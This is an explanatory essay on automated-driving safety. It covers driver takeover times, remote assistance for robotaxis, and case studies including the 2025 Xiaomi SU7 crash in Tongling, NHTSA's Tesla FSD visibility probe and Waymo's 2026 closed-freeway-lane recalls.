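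The slowest of these drivers would have triggered an automatic stop under Regulation No. 157. They may still have been able to respond within ten seconds, because the experiment gave them no reason to hurry, and escalating warnings might have brought them back sooner. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice to design for the whole range of takeover times, not just the average. That seems right whether the slowest drivers were unable to respond faster or just unhurried, because even if most people respond in five seconds, the system still needs a plan for someone who takes twenty.

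### Holding the wheel before understanding the road

All of these figures measure only when the driver resumes control, not how well the driver then drives. Martens and Zhang list this as a limit of their analysis.

Understanding the scene takes longer. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. Placement improved with longer clips up to about 7 to 12 seconds and then levelled off, while speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who takes over after three seconds may therefore know that there is a car in the next lane but not how fast it is catching up, which they need to know before swerving.

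In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane after the automation switched off. They did better when it switched off at regular, predictable intervals than when the timing depended on how long they had looked away from the road.

Drivers take over less well when they are hurried. Gold and colleagues (2013) compared takeover requests made five and seven seconds before an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds reacted faster, but their takeovers were poorer, and drivers returning from automation did worse than a control group who had been driving all along. The fast takeover times in urgent situations in the meta-analysis may therefore be a sign that people grab the wheel before they know what to do.

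Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators and screen-based experiments, where a mistake hurts nobody and participants know that something is likely to happen. Drivers on real roads could be more careful, or they could be much less ready to take over after a month of uneventful commuting.

### Ten seconds is 333 metres

At 120 km/h, a car travels 33 metres a second. The table shows how far the car travels in a given time, what a driver retaking control is likely to have done by then, and what kind of source could give that much warning.

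| Time | Distance | A driver who was looking away | What could warn this early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 67 m | May have a hand on the wheel | The car's own sensors, for an object ahead |
| 5 s | 167 m | Often in control, with a partial picture of the traffic | A long-range sensor in clear weather |
| 10 s | 333 m | Knows roughly where the other cars are, but still judges their speeds poorly | A map, a roadworks notice, a weather report or a car further ahead |

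Regulation No. 157 requires the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which the system operates. It classes braking above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. Braking at that rate after a half-second delay, a car travelling at 120 km/h needs 128 metres to stop, so its sensors must reach at least that far. At 120 km/h, the car covers 128 metres in 3.8 seconds. If it detected a wreck at that distance and waited for a driver who took ten seconds to respond, it would hit the wreck about six seconds before the driver acted.

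Warnings that the model may be wrong can come even later. The lidar monitors that Yatbaz and colleagues compared checked for missed road users up to 50 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds at this speed. The Fraunhofer method compares batches of 50 images with the training data. Filling a batch takes five seconds, by which time the car is 167 metres into the fog. Neither approach gives a driver close to ten seconds before the danger begins.

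So the car itself has to brake for an object in the road, rather than ask the driver to take over. A takeover request suits conditions that the car can handle for a while but not indefinitely, or an end point that it knows about from another source. For a planned exit at 120 km/h, the car needs 333 metres for the ten-second wait and another 139 to stop at 4 metres per second squared, or 472 metres in all. If it decelerates at 1 metre per second squared during the wait, the total falls to 351 metres. The car will also have slowed to 84 km/h by the end of the wait, which makes any mistake by the returning driver less dangerous.

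### Tongling, March 2025

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway near Tongling in Anhui, China, and caught fire. The three university students in it died. The car was running Navigate on Autopilot, a driver-assistance function that steers, controls speed and changes lanes while the driver supervises. Roadworks had closed the car's side of the road and, according to Global Times, diverted traffic into a lane on the opposite side.

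Xiaomi released a timeline from data that it had given to the police, which Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash kills three* (2025) reproduces:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The function is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:44:24 | The car detects an obstacle, warns the driver and starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers left and applies 31% braking |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steers slightly right and applies 38% braking |
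| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports that the driver took over within a second of the warning, which is extremely fast compared with the takeovers in the experiments. It would have counted as a success in a study that measured only takeover time.

The collision came two to four seconds after the warning. Slowing from 116 to 97 km/h, the car would have covered roughly 59 to 118 metres in that time. A driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 97 metres to stop from 116 km/h, so a full stop was possible only near the upper end of that range. If the true interval was three seconds, that reaction and braking would have cut the impact speed from 97 to about 42 km/h, with less than a fifth of the energy. It is unknown why the driver braked so lightly, but someone with one second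 to make sense of a diverted road in the dark may well try to steer through it.

Fortune (2025) reports, from Xiaomi's first account, that the car had earlier issued alerts because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel. The car still continued at 116 km/h. Xiaomi said afterwards that the car's separate automatic emergency braking system did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers, which left the driver as the main protection against hitting them.

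In the Xiaomi crash, advance notice of the roadworks could have helped much more than a faster driver. The closure was in place long before the car arrived, and a ten-second warning at 116 km/h would have come 322 metres before it. But no ten-second rule applied, because the system was driver assistance and the driver was already supposed to be watching the road. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) describes how the crash set off a wider public debate in China about whether such functions are reliable.

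Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* reported in the days after the crash that the Tongling authorities had set up a special investigation team. As far as is publicly known, the team has not published a finding on the cause, so the timeline still rests on the company's account. Meanwhile, on 16 April 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers to test driver-assistance functions thoroughly and not to exaggerate what they can do. In September 2025 it published a draft mandatory standard for such systems, planned to take effect in 2027, which includes checks on the driver's hands and gaze. Those checks address inattention and would help less when an attentive driver has only two seconds to react.

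### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

In Tongling, the warning at least came before the driver acted. The US road-safety agency is investigating whether Tesla's cars warn drivers in time when the cameras can't see properly.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system despite its name, and it perceives the road only with cameras. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when glare, fog or dust degraded the camera images. This software is a runtime monitor meant to tell the driver when to stop trusting the system.

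NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed that stage in March 2026, identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions in which the system failed to detect its own degraded state or alerted the driver too late. In each of these further crashes, the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

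That last finding is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use a monitor to alert the driver, because the monitor and the perception system depended on the same cameras and failed together. Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

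The nine crashes show that warnings can come late in conditions as ordinary as low sun, but not how often they do. Investigators picked these crashes because something had gone wrong, and nobody outside Tesla can count the times an alert came early enough. However, the agency thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden some crashes.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise the problem after an obscured patch comes into view, then to issue an alert, and then to switch itself off. By comparing these intervals with the takeover times above, a designer could largely settle whether a driver has time to take over. NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. In the meta-analysis, drivers took over faster when requests included a sound or vibration than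 when they were purely visual, so the change appears to have made the alert less effective. Tesla may have had a reason, such as too many false alarms, and NHTSA has asked separately what the company changed to reduce needless braking and how much that increased missed detections.

The investigation is still open and is now an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. According to Electrek, the agency typically finishes this stage within 18 months, which would mean by about September 2027, and has historically then either closed the case or pushed for a recall.

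### When asking the driver does some good

There is still a good case for handover. A driver can read a hand-drawn diversion sign, follow a police officer's gestures and drive out of the operational design domain. A minimal risk manoeuvre can do none of these and often leaves the car standing in a live lane.

The comparison with stopping can be made more exact. Let *s* be the chance that a stop in the lane leads to a collision, *r* the share of drivers who respond to a request, *q* the chance that a driver who responds then crashes because of the handover, and *w* the chance of a crash while the car waits for an answer. If all the collisions are about equally severe, asking first is better than stopping straight away when

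w + rq + (1 − r)s < s

which simplifies to

q < s − w/r

In the earlier motorway example, a 15-minute stop in steady traffic had a 0.15% chance of a collision. If the car drives perfectly well while it waits, *w* is zero, and asking the driver to take over is better as long as fewer than 0.15% of the drivers who respond crash as a result. The share who respond doesn't affect this threshold, because a driver who ignores the request adds no risk when the car makes the same stop it would have made anyway.

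If the wait carries a 0.05% risk and 95% of drivers respond, the limit for *q* falls to just under 0.1%. If the wait carries a 0.2% risk, the limit is negative, so no driver is good enough to justify asking first. A car that has lost its forward view should therefore brake while it alerts the driver. The whole case for Level 3 handovers depends on *q*, but nobody has a reliable value for it on real roads.

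The formula also explains why the two real cases look so bad. Both systems relied on a supervising driver, and in both the car's perception was already failing when the warning came. By contrast, when the handover is for a motorway exit two kilometres ahead, the car drives normally while it waits, the driver has time to finish a sentence and look around, and the car stops automatically if the driver has fallen asleep. Handover probably does reduce harm there, and would do so more reliably if the car kept giving some support for the first few seconds after a driver responds quickly, or at least waited until the driver had looked at the mirrors as well as the road.

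A late handover changes who appears to be at fault. In Tongling, the driver had been in control for between one and three seconds at impact, so a record of who was driving at that moment would show the driver. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA avoids this problem by counting any crash in which FSD was on at any point in the preceding 15 seconds. Every regulator should probably use a similar window.

The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving, and that regulators should not underestimate how demanding supervision is. In practice, the blame can fall on the operator. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but the operator, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty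 to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The operator neglected the job, but a company that relies on drivers to watch the road also must not tell them they don't need to. When a driver asked whether texting was now possible with FSD, Elon Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain this and other statements.

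## Can a person at a distance help?

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so the person who helps it may be at a desk in another state or country. SAE distinguishes two kinds of help. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it can't manage, while the automated driving system keeps steering and braking. In remote driving, a person does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating in real time, over a radio link.

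In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff, and six replied that their staff only assist. The truck company Aurora, for example, designed its system so that nobody can steer or brake a truck from outside, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

### One request from start to finish

Motional's reply to the senator describes how a robotaxi gets remote help, for example when its lane is blocked in a crowded pick-up area. The car stops and sends the remote centre information about the scene and a plan for getting past. A remote agent sees the surroundings through the car's outside cameras and either approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to reach an outer lane. The car then checks the path again and doesn't set off if something is in the way. If the agent can't solve the problem,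 the car stays where it is, and Motional may send someone out to it.

Waymo's cars can request remote help while they are still driving, sometimes even when the system could confidently proceed. Software passes the request to an available agent who is certified for that type of question. The agent may only have to check whether the cabin is empty, or may have to suggest a path around an obstacle. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and in most cases the car has resolved the question before the answer arrives. If an Aurora truck gets no answer, it has to make a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

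A remote agent's decision can matter a great deal even though the car does the driving. May Mobility's staff, for instance, can approve choices that take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, which replaces a rule that engineers tested with a person's judgement.

Tesla also allows its remote operators to drive the car. If a robotaxi is stuck, an operator first tries milder commands, such as a new waypoint, a system reboot or a short nudge forwards or backwards. If these fail, the operator can request direct control. The car must be moving at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h), and the system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health before it accepts any commands. The operator can then drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

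Waymo has a tool for a similar purpose. A specially trained agent can prompt a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Waymo doesn't count this as remote driving, although setting a car moving at a chosen steering angle comes close to remote driving. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

### Why it suits a slow car

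The low speed limits make sense because a remote driver always responds late. The picture takes time to reach the operator, the operator takes time to react, and the command takes time to travel back. At speed *v*, the car covers this distance before it responds:

d = v (t_picture + t_reaction + t_command)

Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres. If a remote driver had that delay in both directions and reacted in one second, the total delay would be 1.3 seconds. The table adds braking at 8 metres per second squared, with the optimistic assumption that the brakes take effect immediately.

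| Speed | Distance before the car responds | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 18 m | 30 m |
| 30 km/h | 11 m | 15 m |
| 16 km/h | 5.8 m | 7.0 m |
| 3 km/h | 1.1 m | 1.1 m |

If the person under the umbrella steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the remote driver's command arrives after the impact. The car's own braking, with its half-second delay, would cut the impact speed to 29 km/h.

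Remote assistance is slower still. If an answer takes five seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres before receiving it. That delay is acceptable for a road closure 200 metres ahead, but too long if a child runs into the road. Waymo states that it did not design these requests for avoiding collisions. NTSB investigators report that in the Santa Monica crash, a remote agent became involved only after the car had hit a child. The agent called 911 and later directed the car from the traffic lane to the kerb. A remote person is much better suited to moving the car after a crash, because the car was stationary and someone had to judge when it could safely move.

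(Waymo also writes that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without a person's confirmation. That sits badly with Koopman's advice to wait, but the car in Santa Monica did stay in its lane until the agent directed it, so the design presumably has exceptions.)

Network delay has attracted more political attention than reaction time. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, where the one-way delay is 250 milliseconds. The extra 0.2 seconds there and back hardly matters when an agent takes several seconds to answer a question, but with a remote driver, a car at 50 km/h would travel 2.8 metres further before the driver's response reached it. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has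 established a limit for remote assistance.

Among the other companies, May Mobility gave a usual delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. Motional's images take 300 milliseconds to reach the remote agent, and the agent's reply takes 80 to reach the vehicle. Tesla gave no figure, which is unfortunate because it is the only one of the seven companies whose remote staff drive the vehicles.

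### A wrong answer in Austin

When a request takes seconds, the scene may also change before the answer arrives, so Waymo's cars check the advice against what they perceive at that moment. In one of the company's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. All seven companies assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. An incident in Texas shows the limits of this protection.

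According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped on a street in Austin on 12 January 2026. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. While it was stopped, four other vehicles drove past the bus, and the Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

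In Austin, the car had acted correctly, but it reversed that action after the human check. The car could reject a suggested path with a cyclist in it because it detected the cyclist itself. In Austin, though, it had sent a question about something it was unsure of, so it had little except its own uncertain assessment to check the answer against.

That doubt was still worth something. Suppose the system puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and agents give the wrong answer to such questions 2% of the time. After one "No", the chance that the signals are active is

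(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

This chance is far too high for driving past children when the car could wait until the bus leaves. If a second agent independently gives the same answer, the chance falls to about 0.4%. Two agents looking at the same poor image may well make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that one agent's answer can be enough to keep a car stationary and should not be enough to release it when the car's own evidence contradicts that answer.

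The question may also have been poorly worded. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions would have made the agent check for each. Four drivers had already ignored the bus, which may have made stopping seem unnecessary.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, so being overseas can't be the explanation, and a quarter-second delay would barely change the picture of a bus loading children. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

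The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses by Waymo robotaxis before the company recalled its software in December 2025. Chen's *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA was investigating whether that recall had worked.

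One wrong answer isn't enough to estimate how often remote agents are wrong. Motional says that remote help has never contributed to a crash or near miss involving its vehicles. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information a senator requested about such events as confidential.

### When the connection drops

Losing the connection to a remote operator can be worse than getting a wrong answer if the operator was helping because the automated driving system could not cope. A wrong answer at least leaves the car with a working automated driving system. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* gives the example of an automated car that reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the automated driving system has to bring the car to a safe stop in a place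 where its designers did not intend it to work.

The paper argues that it is unsafe to use remote operation to extend a car's operational design domain to everything its own system can't handle, although people often present it as a way to do this. It proposes a separate domain for remote operation, limited to conditions in which the vehicle can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without any connection. A dedicated on-board system would perform the manoeuvre, and it could be simpler than the full driving system because it only has to stop the car well.

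In the paper's example, the automated system can drive in dry weather on a motorway with a limit of 80 km/h. The remote operator can also drive there in rain, because the stopping system works in rain. Neither the automated system nor the stopping system can handle snow, so an authority might permit the service in summer and refuse it in winter, however good the mobile network is.

Another proposal is to plan routes only through areas with good mobile coverage and to slow down where it worsens. Yet another is to keep a corridor in front of the car free of obstacles, so that it can brake blindly if the connection drops. At 50 km/h, a car that takes 0.3 seconds to recognise a lost connection and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs a clear corridor of 28 metres. Both ideas help, but mobile coverage can't be guaranteed, and a clear corridor in front doesn't stop the vehicle behind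 from hitting the car when it brakes.

Basing the limit on the stop is sounder because it holds however often the connection fails. The paper admits that this approach has a drawback. A system that can always stop the car safely without human help is already a Level 4 system, and companies often turn to remote operators because they don't have one for those conditions. Nobody has yet tested the proposal on a vehicle, and one of the four researchers behind it works for Vay, which operates remotely driven cars.

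A German ordinance of July 2025 permits remotely driven vehicles within an area of operation defined by its roads, network coverage, weather and traffic. The ordinance requires a function that can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, but does not specify the design.

### Who may restart a stopped car

Once a car has reached a minimal risk condition, someone must decide what happens next. Kröger and Brettin, whose list of nearly 30 reasons for a stop appeared earlier, found little published work on this stage. For privately owned automated cars, they give the remote operator three options: leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or let it "limp" to a better place.

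The right option depends on where the car has stopped and why. A car stopped in a motorway lane should move if it can, although the remote connection may fail partway, the damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who have got used to a stationary car may not expect it to set off. A car on the hard shoulder is usually better off staying there, sometimes even when its system is working again. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 seconds to match traffic moving at 90 km/h. In that time, a vehicle behind travelling at that speed gains 156 metres on it, so the car's rear sensors must be able to detect vehicles at least that far away.

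The operator also has to decide quickly. In the earlier example of a car with a dirty camera on a busy motorway, each further minute in the lane added about a 0.01% chance of a collision, and the drive to the refuge carried a 0.1% risk if the car missed 2% of what it should react to. The two risks are equal at ten minutes, so the operator should leave the car in place if a recovery crew can clear the lane within five minutes, but let it drive to the refuge if the crew needs 20. Spending several minutes working out what happened uses up much of the benefit of moving.

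Kröger and Brettin report the following rules on who may approve the restart.

| Rules | Who approves the restart | If the automated system can't move the car |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The system's self-check, a person on board or a remote operator, alone or together, must confirm that the cause has gone | The manufacturer's manual sets the procedure |
| Germany | A remote supervisor checks the manoeuvre the system proposes and accepts it, or picks one of several | The supervisor can suggest another manoeuvre and carry it out, with the automated system switched off if necessary |
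| Switzerland | A remote operator checks and accepts or picks a manoeuvre, as in Germany | Only a driver at the scene may move the car |

The EU wording, read literally, lets a car restart on its own self-check, while the ISO standard for these manoeuvres always requires a person. The ISO position seems safer when a model's misjudgement caused the stop. A self-check can confirm that a computer has rebooted properly, but not that the road is clear if it relies on the model that misjudged it. However, a remote operator mostly sees through the car's sensors, so mud on the camera hampers both the operator and the model.

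The larger gap concerns cars whose problem persists. The rules cover the operator's training and qualifications in some detail, but Kröger and Brettin found nothing on how to remove a defective car from the road or what to do about a partial failure, such as the loss of a backup power supply. To explore such cases, they worked through five of the reasons as chains of yes-or-no questions, in two sessions with up to eight experts. Many chains ended with the car returning to the road temporarily to reduce the risk, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. Kröger and Brettin also warn that the operator may sometimes have only unacceptable options. The chains come from brainstorming and don't show how often such situations arise, but they are a good reason to decide beforehand who is responsible. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car probably shouldn't drive at all on roads where it would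 stop in an unacceptable position.

### Seventy people for three thousand cars

A car can get remote help only if an operator is free. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for about 43 cars, although not all of the cars are on the road at once. The figure is probably out of date. Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas by September, up from six in February, but had not disclosed the size of its fleet. The other six companies gave the senator no comparable numbers. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress.

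Waymo's ratio rules out a hidden driver for every car, but it does not prove Human Progress's further claim that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 42 million seconds of attention a week, and Waymo's cars make 400,000 trips in that time, so the agents have up to 106 seconds per trip. If a request takes 20 seconds, the staff could answer five on every trip. The true number may be far lower, but all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help.

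The ratio also gives no idea of what happens when many cars need help together, as they did in San Francisco's power cut. A simple model shows how quickly a queue can form. Let *A* be the number of agents. One group of *n₁* cars each drives for a time *T₁* between requests, and each of those requests takes an agent a time *s₁*. A second group has its own values. If the agents are all busy and every car stands still until it gets an answer, the waiting time *W* settles where

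n₁s₁ / (T₁ + W + s₁) + n₂s₂ / (T₂ + W + s₂) = A

A remote support team with half its staff idle on average can still be far too small during a widespread disruption. In an invented example, 70 agents support 3,000 cars, and each car sends a request after every 30 minutes of driving. Each request takes an agent 20 seconds, so fewer than half of the agents are busy and a car gets an answer almost at once. If a power cut then causes 1,000 of the cars to send a request after every five minutes of driving, the wait rises to about a minute and a half for every car in the fleet, including those in other cities. If requests about junctions without working traffic lights each take an agent 40 seconds, the wait rises to about seven minutes. Real cars, however, resolve many of their questions while they wait.

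The same surge can overwhelm other forms of help. SFCTA reports that Waymo told the city hearing on the power cut that the surge had also delayed answers on the hotline for firefighters and police. More agents would shorten the queue only if they had the right training. At Waymo, only a US-based team handles collisions and other complex events, so a free agent in the Philippines can't take over those requests. Zoox monitors its staff's workload in real time and, if necessary, calls in more people, passes requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Limiting the number of cars to what the staff can handle is the most dependable of these measures, provided the company does it before the cars are stuck.

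No US federal standard governs remote assistance. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was working on a bill to regulate where remote staff work, how long the connection delay can be, what qualifications staff need and what companies must report. Of these rules, the reporting requirements would probably help most, provided they covered how many requests cars send, how long the slowest answers take and how often the answers are wrong.

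## What can an operator do when a whole fleet makes the same mistake?

Remote staff can only respond to requests for help that cars send, and a car sends no request when its model classifies a coned-off lane as open with high confidence. Its monitors raise no alarm either. Even the geometric detector described earlier might not help, because there is no obstacle in the gap between two traffic cones.

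When one car makes a mistake, every other car with the same software is likely to make the same mistake in the same place. Suppose a fleet's cars drive past closed freeway (motorway) lanes 200 times a night and the model misreads the closure once in 1,000 times. Even at that low error rate, a car will enter a closed lane about every five nights, and more often as the fleet grows. These entries tend to cluster, because after one car misreads a row of cones, the next can misread it too.

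Because the cars make the same mistake in the same place, the operator can use the first one to prevent later ones. If a car passes every 15 minutes and the operator needs 20 minutes after the first entry to remove that stretch of road from the map, only the first two cars that night enter the closed lane. But somebody has to notice the first entry, and the car itself is the least likely to detect it, so the report may have to come from a passenger, a road worker or the police.

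### The operator's tools

An operator's crudest option is to withdraw the whole fleet from a type of road, such as freeways. Cars can identify freeways from their map and position, so this restriction works no matter how wrong the camera model is.

An operator can also keep its cars out of a smaller area, and emergency officials in California can now require this. Under rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), officials can send a company an electronic boundary around an incident, and the company must direct its cars to leave the area within two minutes. That is fast for a city street, but a car at 100 km/h covers 3.3 kilometres in that time and could reach a freeway crash before receiving the instruction.

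An operator can similarly limit the weather in which its fleet drives. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road, even after detecting that the lane might be impassable. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened the weather limits and updated the maps, and NHTSA records that all affected cars had these changes by 20 April 2026. Such limits depend on the operator predicting where and when roads will flood, so they would not help with a burst water main on a dry day.

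Lowering the whole fleet's top speed makes a collision in a closed lane less deadly, though it doesn't keep cars out of the lane. On the injury curve used earlier, a pedestrian's risk of death is 96% at 90 km/h and 28% at 50 km/h. Since a slow car on an open freeway is a hazard, the lower limit makes most sense near known roadworks, where other traffic should be slowing too. The California rules also allow the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, to limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive.

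New software usually takes longer. If the old version has a safety defect, US law requires the company to report it to NHTSA and carry out a recall. A robotaxi company owns its cars, so it can install the software itself without sending letters to owners or having them visit a garage. The remedy may also include changes other than software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, includes both a software release and a map update in the remedy. Sometimes the cars are fixed before the recall begins. When Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses, all of them already had the new software, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The filing is still useful because the company has to describe the defect and the remedy in public.

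### Thirteen cars in the spring

Waymo used several of these tools in 2026, after its cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes.

| Date | What Waymo changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 April | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars respond to closures | Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May |
| 19 May | Restricted freeway driving again | Freeway service began to resume on 25 June |
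| 16 to 29 June | Installed new software and changed its operations | Eight entries between 1 October and 6 November |
| 6 November | Updated the software to reduce exposure to closed lanes | Three entries on 9 November |
| By 17 November | Stopped driverless freeway trips in all markets | Still in force at the end of November |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the spring incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise signs closing the entry ramps and drove into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking the adjacent lane as closed.

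Waymo says this happened because the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause is a planning error. A car might detect every cone correctly and still choose to drive between two of them to get round a slow lorry, and a monitor that measures uncertainty in perception would not flag the error.

The cars could also be travelling fast when this happened. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple in San Francisco whose robotaxi accelerated through a construction zone in May while police chased it.

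All 3,871 Waymo cars capable of driving on freeways without a human had the defect. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area entries, and its safety board decided on a recall on 8 June. When Waymo first filed the report on 17 June, it described the remedy only in outline. For about a month, the protection came from the freeway restriction rather than the recall.

The new software recognized construction zones better and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Outside the software, Waymo got better at identifying planned roadworks in advance and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered them.

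### Closed lanes again

The entries resumed in the autumn. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass police who were running a "traffic break". In a traffic break, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, often so that somebody can clear the road ahead. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

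On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In a statement, it called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED that restrictions and corrective actions had followed the incidents of 18 May, and that the latest incidents happened after those measures (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

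The order became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had also paused freeway driving in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as well as in the Bay Area and Los Angeles. On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, which it announced the next day (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already corrected in software.

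The other recall concerns the closed lanes and had no final remedy at the end of November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo kept the cars off freeways, and in early December no date for their return was public. Before the cars can return to freeways in California, Waymo must show the DMV that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

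### Why the earlier fixes did not last

Each fix seems to have been narrower than the problem. The April measures came after cars entered planned roadworks through closed ramps, but the cars in May entered from the next lane, past cones. Better information about planned closures also helps only if it is right, and road crews start late, move cones and close lanes at short notice after a crash.

The June software made the car slow when it detected a possible construction zone. This measure depended on the same ability that had failed, because a car that missed the zone would not slow. The improved response to emergency vehicles also required the car to detect that it might be in a construction zone. On Interstate 280, police were holding back traffic on an open freeway, so the improved response may never have been triggered.

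In its second recall filing, quoted by Wilkins, Waymo described the 6 November update as a way to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". That normally means meeting fewer closures, for instance by choosing other routes. It doesn't help a car recognise the closures it still meets. Three days after the update, three cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones.

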